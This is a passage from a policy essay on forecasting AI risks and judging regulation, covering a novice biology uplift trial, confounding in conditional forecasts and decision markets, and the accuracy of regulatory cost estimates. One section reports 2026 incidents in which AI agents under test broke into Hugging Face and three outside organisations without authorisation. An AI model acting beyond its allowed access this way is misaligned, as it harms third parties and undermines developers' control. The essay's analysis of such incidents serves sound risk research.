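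The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited powers under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

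Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released the models. The decision follows the question's wording, but it leaves the question open even though a forecaster who predicted strong government action in 2026 would have been right.

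### A laboratory test of one step

Most of these forecasts assume that more capable AI makes people more dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption directly. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. Participants were given goals but no laboratory instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

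The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who didn't have AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

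Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, people with AI finished about six days sooner, and 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across the tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI did worst at assembling DNA, where it often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

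Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict them.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial's main result is compatible with a ratio that large, but it rules out the predicted increase of 15 percentage points, which would have required about 21 successes in the AI group if the internet group had done as well as forecast. The forecasters overestimated how much novices could do in eight weeks, with or without AI. The virologists overestimated it most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the differences between groups of forecasters were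 not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

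Such a small change is defensible, because the trial used 2025 models and novices, while the outbreak question was about 2028 and covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists. But the forecasters' answers aren't very consistent. When they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, they gave a median risk of 0.3%. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. The second case involved newer models and a fivefold uplift, whereas they had expected the 2025 models to roughly double the success rate. Still, they gave quite different risks for similar success rates with AI, so the doubling in risk that they attached to a fivefold uplift is a weak basis for a risk model.

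### Overestimated help and underestimated progress

The same kinds of forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI's test results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in the 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. More recent forecasts have also looked cautious. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. During the survey, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

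So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how well novices would do with AI. A risk model multiplies AI ability by how much that ability helps people. If an analyst's estimate of the first is half the true figure and the estimate of the second is twice the true figure, the product is right by luck. Correcting only the estimate of ability would make the hazard estimate twice as high as it should be.

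The biorisk estimates described earlier face this problem. AI had matched the top virologists by April 2025, so the experts' answers implied a yearly risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The laboratory trial began two months later with the leading models of the time, and novices got little measurable benefit. This result is evidence against simply replacing 0.3% with 1.5%, but not evidence that the risk stayed at 0.3%, because an experienced biologist would know when the AI was wrong and might gain much more from it than a novice.

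A rule that takes effect when AI passes a benchmark would also start earlier than forecast, when the danger is smaller than expected, so its early costs would be higher and its early benefits lower. But AI's practical help may catch up with its test scores. After seeing the trial results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If AI's practical help does catch up, these predictions could prove too low for the same reason their benchmark forecasts did.

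The results also don't show which group a government should ask. Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial but the least accurate on the benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. A regulator would do better to use both groups and check how accurate each is on the particular step being forecast.

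### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that had gone wrong. Both companies reported further incidents in September. Analysts can therefore begin to count cases of AI agents accessing outside systems without authorisation, instead of relying only on experts to judge whether this could happen.

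The number of loss-of-control incidents depends on how "incident" and "loss of control" are defined. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or hundreds. There were several cases within a few months if losing control means that an AI acts outside the limits its developer set, but none if it means that people can never regain control.

Outsiders also can't calculate the rate of incidents, because they don't know how many tests the companies ran. Five incidents in a thousand tests would be alarming, but five in ten million would be much less so. Several of the known incidents happened during hacking tests, in which the agents were already trying to attack something, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. But some incidents came to light only months later, and others may remain undiscovered.

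Minor incidents are weak evidence of how often a major one will happen. Suppose investigators had records of ten comparable incidents, none of which killed 50 people. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance that the next one would kill that many could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such incidents, and the estimate would hold only if future AI were no more dangerous than the AI in the records.

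The incidents should still raise estimates of the risk of smaller disasters somewhat. When the panel's survey closed, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, its respondents already thought cyberattacks were among the most likely causes of an AI event with 50 deaths. The attack showed that agents could complete one step towards such an event without anyone telling them to attack that target. It gives much less reason to change estimates of the risk of an epidemic, which would involve different abilities and a lot of laboratory work.

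Of the hazards in these forecasts, cybercrime losses are counted every year, and unauthorised access by AI agents is starting to be counted. There is no count for an AI-enabled epidemic with 100,000 deaths, a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity or a permanent loss of control. Laboratory trials can measure how often novices succeed at a step towards the epidemic, but not how often such epidemics would occur. Even with a long record, forecasters may disagree about how often a hazard occurs. In the 2022 tournament, teams estimating the risk of a natural epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity had centuries of history, but Williams reports that their starting rates still ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. They disagreed about which centuries to include and how far to trust the older evidence.

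The record of incidents involving AI agents is short and consists largely of what companies chose to disclose. If companies had to report incidents, along with how many tests and agents they had run, regulators would have an incident rate to forecast. In the first few years, a rise in that rate could simply mean that companies had started looking for incidents.

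## Does a conditional forecast show what a policy would cause?

If regulators collected incident rates, they might find that AI incidents were most common in the countries with the strictest laws. The laws might be useless or harmful, but countries with many incidents would also have had more reason to pass them. Forecasts of a policy's effect have the same problem. An expert estimating the chance of a catastrophe "given that the government adopts the rule" has to consider why a government would adopt it, and one likely reason is that something alarming has happened.

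The expert's answer is a conditional forecast, but a government deciding whether to adopt the rule needs a causal forecast of what imposing it would do. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(harm | rule) and the causal one as P(harm | do(rule)). The two are equal if the government's decision gives no information about the danger.

### How a useful rule can appear to quadruple the risk

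The example rule for AI developers prevents 18% of the expected harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it prevents 18% of catastrophes in both the dangerous world and the safer one. Suppose also that the government notices warning signs, so the rule has an 80% chance of passing in the dangerous world and a 20% chance in the safer one.

| | Dangerous world | Safer world | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
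| Chance that this is the true world | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of this world with the rule | 20% × 80% = 16% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 32% |
| Chance of this world without the rule | 20% × 20% = 4% | 80% × 80% = 64% | 68% |
| Yearly hazard without the rule | 4.2% | 0.2% | |
| Yearly hazard with the rule (18% lower) | 3.444% | 0.164% | |

The rule passes in 32% of cases, and half of those are in the dangerous world. The yearly chance of a catastrophe given the rule is therefore:

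50% × 3.444% + 50% × 0.164% = 1.80%

Only 4 of the 68 percentage points without the rule, or 5.9%, belong to the dangerous world. The chance given no rule is:

5.9% × 4.2% + 94.1% × 0.2% = 0.44%

A forecaster who answered both questions perfectly would say that a catastrophe was four times as likely with the rule as without it. But imposing the rule doesn't change which world is real, so a causal forecast keeps the original 20% and 80%:

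- with the rule imposed: 20% × 3.444% + 80% × 0.164% = 0.82%
- without it: 20% × 4.2% + 80% × 0.2% = 1.00%

If each catastrophe does $100 billion of harm, the rule prevents $180 million of expected harm a year. But an official who subtracted one conditional forecast from the other would conclude that the rule caused nearly $1.4 billion of harm.

Statisticians call this confounding. The confounder is the level of danger, which affects both whether the rule passes and how much harm occurs. Confounding can also make a rule look more effective than it is. If companies with dangerous models were better at blocking laws, the rule might have a 20% chance of passing in the dangerous world and an 80% chance in the safer one. The conditional forecasts would then be 0.36% with the rule and 2.20% without it, and the rule would appear to prevent 84% of catastrophes.

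This matters even if the government is only slightly responsive to the danger. If the rule's chance of passing were 25% in the dangerous world and 20% in the safer one, the conditional forecasts would be 0.94% with the rule and 0.96% without it, and the rule would seem to do almost nothing. Because the hazard differs between the two worlds by a factor of 21, even weak evidence about which one is real can hide an 18% effect.

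### A survey that asked for causes

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, in one or more incidents. The median answer was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

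In the first of two surveys, participants said how their forecast would change if they knew that certain events would happen by 2030. The median expert would roughly triple their forecast of the risk if they knew there would be a conflict between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year. Williams and colleagues warn that these answers aren't estimates of what the events would cause.

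A person's overall forecast of the risk must lie between their forecast if the event happens and their forecast if it doesn't, so they can't coherently put the risk below their overall forecast in both cases. A third of the participants gave at least one incoherent answer, but the researchers dropped fewer than 5% of forecasts for this reason.

In the second survey, in mid-2024, 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters answered questions about policies. They were told to count only the changes in risk that a policy would cause. For instance, an arms control treaty between the United States and Russia might lower the risk by limiting the number of weapons, but it might also be a sign that relations had improved. Participants were to count the effect of the limits and ignore what the treaty suggested about relations. They also estimated the chance that governments would carry out each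 policy by a deadline that left about three years for the decision.

| Policy | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by all nuclear-armed states of how a launch could happen by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
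| Limits on risky uses of AI in five states' nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's power to order a launch alone | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ban on making new material for weapons, signed by seven states | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The instruction specifies the right quantity, but participants may have found it hard to follow. In the description they read, all nine nuclear-armed states actively participate in the crisis network by 2030. It is difficult to imagine North Korea and the United States doing that without also imagining better relations between them, so some participants may have counted the better relations despite the instruction.

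The answers for all six policies together give a small hint of this. If each policy cut the remaining risk by the superforecasters' median figure, the six would cut it by 36%, but the superforecasters said 42%. The gap could arise because medians don't have to multiply exactly, or because some policies may reinforce others. But agreement on all six would also be a strong sign of a friendlier world, and participants influenced by that would overstate the policies' effect. The experts' answers don't show this pattern. Their separate figures combine to a 65% cut, more than the 50% they gave for the package, perhaps because they thought the policies overlapped.

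Williams and colleagues also measured each reduction against the participant's overall forecast, which already allows for some chance that the policy is adopted. This makes little difference for the crisis network, because experts gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. If adoption were unrelated to the danger, comparing it with a world without the network would raise the estimated reduction from 25% to about 28%. But the same method would badly understate the effect of the example rule. The overall chance of a catastrophe there is 0.87%, so a correct causal forecast of 0.82% would look like a 6% reduction instead of 18%.

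Both surveys included a US promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as an event in the first survey and as a policy in the second. In principle, comparing the answers would show how much participants had inferred from the event beyond what the promise itself would cause. However, only people who chose questions on China and the United States received the policy version, and just ten experts did.

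### AI Pathways

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI and AI policy took part. They wanted to find the policies that would most reduce the risk of extinction from AI whose goals conflict with people's.

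The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI advanced and how much laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts listed the developments most likely to lead to each scenario, and the organisers turned about 20 of these into forecasting questions about government policies and agreements between laboratories.

For hardware policies, such as restrictions on AI chips, participants estimated the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An actor counted if it had trained a model with at least about a tenth of the computation used for the first AI to transform society. The median estimates were 51% and 68%. The lower figure is presumably for a world with the policies, since restrictions would make it harder for new developers to catch up.

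Comparing forecasts with and without a policy doesn't isolate the policy's effect unless forecasters ignore what its adoption would reveal, as participants in the nuclear survey were told to do. For example, in a story from the workshop, terrorists use an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads to a treaty that limits the training of large models and requires chips that authorities can track and switch off. In the same story, advanced AI stays so expensive that only four actors can build the best models. A forecaster with this story in mind would expect few actors in a world with chip controls, even if the controls did nothing to limit the number. The gap of 17 percentage points could therefore be partly or entirely due to confounding.

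Also, only five or six people answered each question on average, so one or two of them could have moved a median considerably, and Metaculus cautioned readers against treating the forecasts as authoritative. Even if chip controls did reduce the number of developers, they might not reduce the harm. Fewer developers might find it easier to agree on safety measures, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that depending on a few models is itself dangerous.

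### Betting on policies

Larger groups can produce conditional forecasts by betting. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to advise them on decisions. He calls the version for governments futarchy. *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a decision to move troops. One contract pays $1 if the troops move and war follows, and another pays $1 if the troops move, whether or not war follows. If the contracts trade at 6 cents and 20 cents, the prices imply a 30% chance of war if the troops move (6 ÷ 20). Similar contracts give an estimate of the chance of war if the troops stay, and the government compares the two.

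The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objected that these prices reflect correlation. That year, a market that used play money gave an 18% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets put the chance of a no-fly zone at 5% and the overall chance of nuclear use at 6%. Together, these prices imply the chance of nuclear use without a no-fly zone:

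(6% − 5% × 18%) ÷ 95% = 5.4%

A no-fly zone might cause a nuclear war because NATO and Russian planes would clash. But declaring one would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might send tanks as well. Traders who want to make money should take both into account, and the price doesn't show how much each contributes.

In 2015 the blogger Anders_H had already described the problem in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which imagines a market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In the example, whether Kim Jong-un is still in power in North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack. The market therefore links Clinton's election to a nuclear attack even though electing her wouldn't cause one.

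In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses two coins to show that a government can't avoid this just by promising to do whatever the market recommends. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for each coin. The organisers flip the coin whose bets have the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

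Someone who wants heads should choose coin A. But if traders expect to learn which way coin B always lands before the betting closes, they should be willing to pay almost $1 for a bet on it. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip the coin and the bet will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the traders will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran this game as a real market, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

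### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are biased and says he has discussed the problem since 1999. He argues that it arises only when the decision-maker uses information that appeared after traders set the price. In Bailey's game, traders had learned about coin B by the time betting closed, so the prices were right by then.

Dynomight's second version of the game is harder to fix. Each day the organisers have a 1-in-30 chance of settling the bets and a 1-in-30 chance of revealing the truth about coin B. A trader should then pay about 74 cents for a bet on coin B, so the organisers will flip it if they settle the bets before revealing the truth, even though coin A is the better choice. Hanson agrees that nobody should base a decision on such a price. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third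 option.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing exactly when the decision will come. In the example, this would work if officials relied only on evidence that traders had already seen. Traders would then learn nothing new from the decision about which world was real, and the conditional forecast would be 18% lower with the rule than without it.

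Governments would find these conditions hard to meet for AI. Officials may have companies' confidential test results, which they can't publish or bet on. A law can also take years to pass, with new evidence arriving throughout. Hanson illustrates the bias with a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, and finds that under most of the assumptions he tries, the bias doesn't change which option looks better. That is more reassuring for a board, whose choice of executive may have a large effect on the share price, than for a government considering a rule with an 18% effect on a hazard that may vary by a factor of 21.

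In the comments on their post, Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that market prices settle on the causal probability. Hanson answered that they settle on whichever estimate is most profitable, and that this is the estimate to use for decisions. Dynomight wants more conditional markets but would treat them sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics. Both now accept that the bias can occur, but they disagree about how often it would matter.

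Another commenter argued that the coin argument applies mainly to options that are unlikely to win, because people who push an option into first place will have their bets settled on the result. If so, a market could pick the best policy even if its prices for the others were wrong. Those prices would still be a poor basis for a cost-benefit analysis, which needs the size of a policy's effect as well as its rank.

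### Asking about an imposed policy

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a lottery unrelated to AI forces the government to adopt the rule on a certain date, and that everything before then has gone as they expect. They would then answer again, supposing that the lottery forbids the rule. This wording makes the nuclear survey's instruction more concrete, because the result of a lottery gives no information about the danger. The safeguard forecasts in the biorisk study would be easier to interpret if the study had introduced the safeguards this way.

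The question should also specify who enforces the rule, since a government forced to act by a lottery might enforce it half-heartedly. And it should compare the rule with whatever the government would otherwise do, including passing a weaker rule.

Forecasters can check a conditional forecast if the government adopts the rule for its usual reasons, but nobody can score a forecast about a lottery that never took place, because it has no outcome. Researchers could still ask the same people for both kinds of forecast. In the example, a careful forecaster would answer 1.80% and 0.44% to the conditional questions and 0.82% and 1.00% to the causal ones. Someone who gave the same answers to both must either believe that the government's decision was unrelated to the danger or have misunderstood the question.

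### Fixing the hazard level first

Researchers can also ask about each world separately. In the example, the conditional forecasts are 3.444% with the rule and 4.2% without it in the dangerous world, and 0.164% and 0.2% in the safer world. Both pairs show the true reduction of 18%. Weighting them by the worlds' original probabilities of 20% and 80% gives the correct averages of 0.82% with the rule and 1.00% without it.

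This approach works only if the hazard level is the only confounder. Suppose that half the possible governments in the dangerous world are competent. Competent governments face a yearly risk of 2.8% without the rule and have a 90% chance of passing it, while the others face 5.6% and have a 70% chance. The average risk without the rule is still 4.2%, and the average chance of passing it is still 80%. But the conditional forecasts for the dangerous world are now 3.3% with the rule and 4.9% without it, so the rule appears to prevent a third of catastrophes, partly because competent governments are more likely to adopt it.

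Dynomight dislikes this remedy for a related reason. Forecasters have to hold constant everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision changes. If the example rule worked by delaying dangerous models, a question that fixed the number of dangerous models in 2030 would remove the effect it was supposed to measure. The question should therefore fix the hazard level as it stands just before the rule begins.

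Conditioning on an early decision and a later outcome helps for a similar reason, because a catastrophe in 2030 can't cause a law in 2028. But a hidden danger in 2028 could still cause both the law and the catastrophe.

### Randomising some decisions

Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die before a decision. On 19 of the numbers, traders get their money back and the decision-maker is free to choose. On the twentieth, a coin flip determines which option is chosen, and the bets count. Traders then have a reason to predict what each option would cause, because they can't infer anything else about the situation from a choice made by coin flip.

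Hanson thinks it would be less harmful to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that a government would otherwise have adopted, since cancelling a planned change usually does less damage than making an unwanted one. The example shows that the market would have to count only the random rejections.

| Group | Share of all cases | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted | 30.4% | 1.80% |
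| Rule rejected at random | 1.6% | 2.20% |
| Rule rejected in the normal way | 68% | 0.44% |
| All rejections together | 69.6% | 0.48% |

The random rejections have the same mix of worlds as the adoptions, so comparing 2.20% with 1.80% gives the correct reduction of 18%. If a market lumped all the rejections together, the comparison would be between 0.48% and 1.80%, and the rule would still look harmful.

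Half of the cases where the government wants to adopt the rule are in the dangerous world, so the rule's expected net benefit in those cases is $246 million a year. Rejecting it at random 5% of the time would cost about $12 million a year on average. That may be worth paying for a good forecast, but a minister would struggle to explain a random rejection after a catastrophe. Dynomight hoped that NATO would not decide on a no-fly zone by lottery. Forecasters outside government also can't make a legislature randomise. A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, a defence of decision markets, wanted to know the chance that Apple would win if it sued them, but couldn't commit Apple to suing at random.

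Hanson has also proposed bets on elections that count only if the vote is nearly tied, when chance more or less picks the winner. Bets on a law could likewise count only if it passes or fails by one vote. Governments wouldn't have to randomise anything, but a narrow victory might affect what happens next, for instance by encouraging companies to challenge the law.

A single lottery would not show whether the forecasts were right, because there would probably be no catastrophe that year whichever way it came out. Randomising removes the confounding from the forecast, but the forecast still depends on judgement.

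### Forecasting something measurable

That limit matters less for outcomes that are common or quick to measure, as in the laboratory trial with novices. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so anyone who predicted the difference between the groups was predicting the effect of access to AI, and the results came within months. Dynomight proposes a large-scale version in which traders would bet on the results of a hundred proposed experiments. Funders would run a random 5% of the experiments, refund the bets on the others, and use the predictions to decide which of those were also worth running.

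A regulator could do something similar by phasing in a rule. In an invented example, the government requires companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders, and chooses half of them at random to start a year early. Inspectors then place disguised test orders for dangerous sequences and find that companies accept 40% of them without the rule and 10% with it. Forecasters could predict both figures in advance, and the difference would be an effect of the rule.

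An intermediate outcome without random assignment can be just as confounded as a catastrophe, as the count of AI developers in AI Pathways shows. Even with random assignment, someone has to estimate how the intermediate outcome affects the harm. In the DNA example, the rule cuts the acceptance of dangerous orders by three quarters, but its effect on an attacker's chance of success depends on how many companies the attacker approaches, which the trial doesn't measure. If each company decides independently, an attacker who approached five would find at least one willing to sell 92% of the time without the rule and 41% with it, a cut of a little over half. If the attacker approached 20, the chance would still be 88% with the rule.

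## How accurate are forecasts of a regulation's costs and benefits?

In the DNA example, forecasters would learn within a year how accurate they had been. Agencies seldom learn how accurate their forecasts of a rule's costs and benefits were, because hardly anyone studies a rule in detail after it takes effect. The main reviews are American and mostly cover familiar hazards such as pollution and workplace accidents.

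### Two reviews of past forecasts

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts of direct costs with later estimates for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules. The researchers consulted more than 50 experts to find candidates. They kept only rules that had both a forecast from a regulatory agency and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an independent analyst. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's stated range or within 25% of the forecast.

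The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, also looked at benefits. Its *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) applied the 25% test to 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996.

| Review | What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules | Reduction in pollution or other harm | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
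| | Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| | Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| OMB, 47 rules | Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| | Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| | Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

The benefit forecasts were less accurate than they appear in the table. Twelve of the 18 accurate ones were for pesticide bans, where OMB measured the benefit as the reduction in pesticide use, so any ban that stayed in force achieved it by definition. Without the 13 pesticide rules, agencies overestimated the benefits of 18 of the remaining 26 rules with a known result. For three workplace safety rules, on logging, scaffolding and electric power generation, the later study found no benefit.

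OMB noted that this pattern fits the theory that organisations produce information favourable to their own actions. But an agency with that motive should also underestimate costs, and neither review found that agencies usually did. By 2011 at least ten surveys had compared forecast costs with later estimates, and in each survey most forecasts were higher. Such surveys can share cases, so they aren't fully independent. For example, OMB's sample includes 15 of the 28 rules in the 2000 paper.

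### Cheaper compliance and incomplete compliance

Companies often find a cheaper way to comply than the agency expected. When the United States set out to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts assumed that scrubbers, which remove the gas from smoke, would catch 80% to 85% of it. According to Harrington and colleagues, they typically caught about 95%. Analysts also expected that some older boilers could burn a blend with no more than 5% low-sulphur coal, but those boilers could burn one with 40%. Officials thought that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took steps to avoid this and had to destroy three.

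Agencies tend to leave such discoveries out of their forecasts because they often have to show that a workable way to comply already exists. Forecasts may be least accurate when a rule lets companies choose how to comply. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 paper used market incentives, such as permits that companies could trade, and regulators overestimated the costs of seven. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also stressed flexibility when it reassessed its mercury rule, according to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022). An AI rule could similarly set a maximum level of risk and let developers decide how to stay within it, but only if regulators could measure the risk.

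Part of the saving may come from delay, because innovation takes time. Harrington and colleagues suggest that a rule taking effect years after industry first protests may cost less than forecast, even though the forecast would have been about right if the rule had started immediately.

A low cost can also mean that companies haven't complied. In an example adapted from the 1999 paper, each of 100 factories can cut its daily emissions by 75 units for $200,000. The agency forecasts a total cost of $20 million and a daily cut of 7,500 units. If only half the factories comply, the cost is $10 million, and a reviewer will conclude that the agency's forecast was twice the true figure. But the cut in emissions is also half as large, so each unit still costs $2,667, as forecast.

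Industry spent far less than forecast on complying with a 1970s coke oven rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, mainly because compliance was incomplete. The Office of Management and Budget found that the equipment changes OSHA had called for weren't feasible. The forecast of total spending was therefore too high partly because OSHA had underestimated the cost of full compliance.

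Full compliance doesn't guarantee the forecast benefit either. Under an EPA vehicle inspection programme, repairs cost slightly more than forecast but reduced emissions by much less than predicted.

### How far to trust the reviews

OMB describes its 47 rules as a convenience sample, meaning it used whatever rules others had already studied. They make up less than 10% of the major rules issued in the period. Pesticide bans account for more than a quarter of the sample because one researcher had studied them systematically. Harrington and colleagues suspect that rules with market incentives are over-represented in their own sample because economists find them interesting and the data are easier to get. The counts therefore show that large errors are common, but they can't give the error rate for regulation in general.

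The later figures are also estimates, because researchers can observe what happened under a rule but not what would have happened without it. In response to OMB's report, Hahn, Litan and Malik wanted it to describe the shortcomings of after-the-fact analysis. The two reviews disagree about a ban on using the pesticide dinoseb on peanuts. Harrington and colleagues judged that the EPA had overestimated the cost, because farmers received permission to use a cheaper substitute, but OMB judged that the EPA had underestimated it, because the substitute was less effective and nobody had counted the lost crops.

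Most of the benefit comparisons use physical quantities, such as lives saved, so they don't test the monetary values that agencies assign to those benefits. These comparisons also can't test forecasts of very rare disasters, so a reviewer could check the cost of the example rule for AI developers but not its benefit.

An inaccurate forecast doesn't always lead to a bad decision. US officials overestimated the benefits of the third brake light on cars by a factor of eight and underestimated its cost by half. This made the forecast ratio of benefits to costs 16 times too high, but the light was still very cost-effective. The example AI rule has much less room for error, because its forecast benefit of $180 million is only 1.2 times its cost of $150 million. OMB found overestimates large enough to take that ratio below 1 for 22 of its 47 rules. If forecasts for the AI rule were no better, it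 would have nearly an even chance of costing more than it saved, and its hazard is much less certain than those addressed by most of OMB's rules.

### Rival estimates for the EU AI Act

Nobody can yet review the main costs of the EU AI Act in this way, partly because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. But in 2021 two organisations made very different forecasts of the Act's costs, even though they used some of the same figures.

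Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of complying with the law for an average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, they listed the required tasks, took the time for each from standard tables, and checked the results with experts and companies. Human oversight would cost €7,764, and making the product robust and accurate would cost €10,733. Training data, record-keeping and information for users brought the total to €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost.

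The study projected that the cost in 2025 would be about 36% lower, because companies would do some of the work without a law and get better at the rest. Assuming 10% of AI products would be high-risk, it estimated that the law would cost the global AI industry €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion that year.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied the study's 17% estimate of compliance costs by the highest estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. That would treat every AI system as high-risk, whereas the Commission expected 5% to 15% to be.

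The headline figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers a single year worldwide and the other five years in Europe. But if CEPS is right about the method, Mueller's total implies investment of about €182 billion (€31 billion ÷ 17%). The table applies different assumptions to that sum and, for simplicity, uses the 36% reduction for all five years.

| Share of AI investment covered | Five-year cost if companies start from nothing | Five-year cost after the 36% reduction |
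|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31 billion | €19.8 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion | €6.9 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1 billion |

Changing the share from 100% to 10% divides the cost by ten, whereas accounting for existing practice and learning divides it by only 1.6. The 35% is Mueller's figure for the share of the economy in high-risk sectors. CEPS objected that the law covers particular uses within those sectors, such as assessing students, rather than whole sectors.

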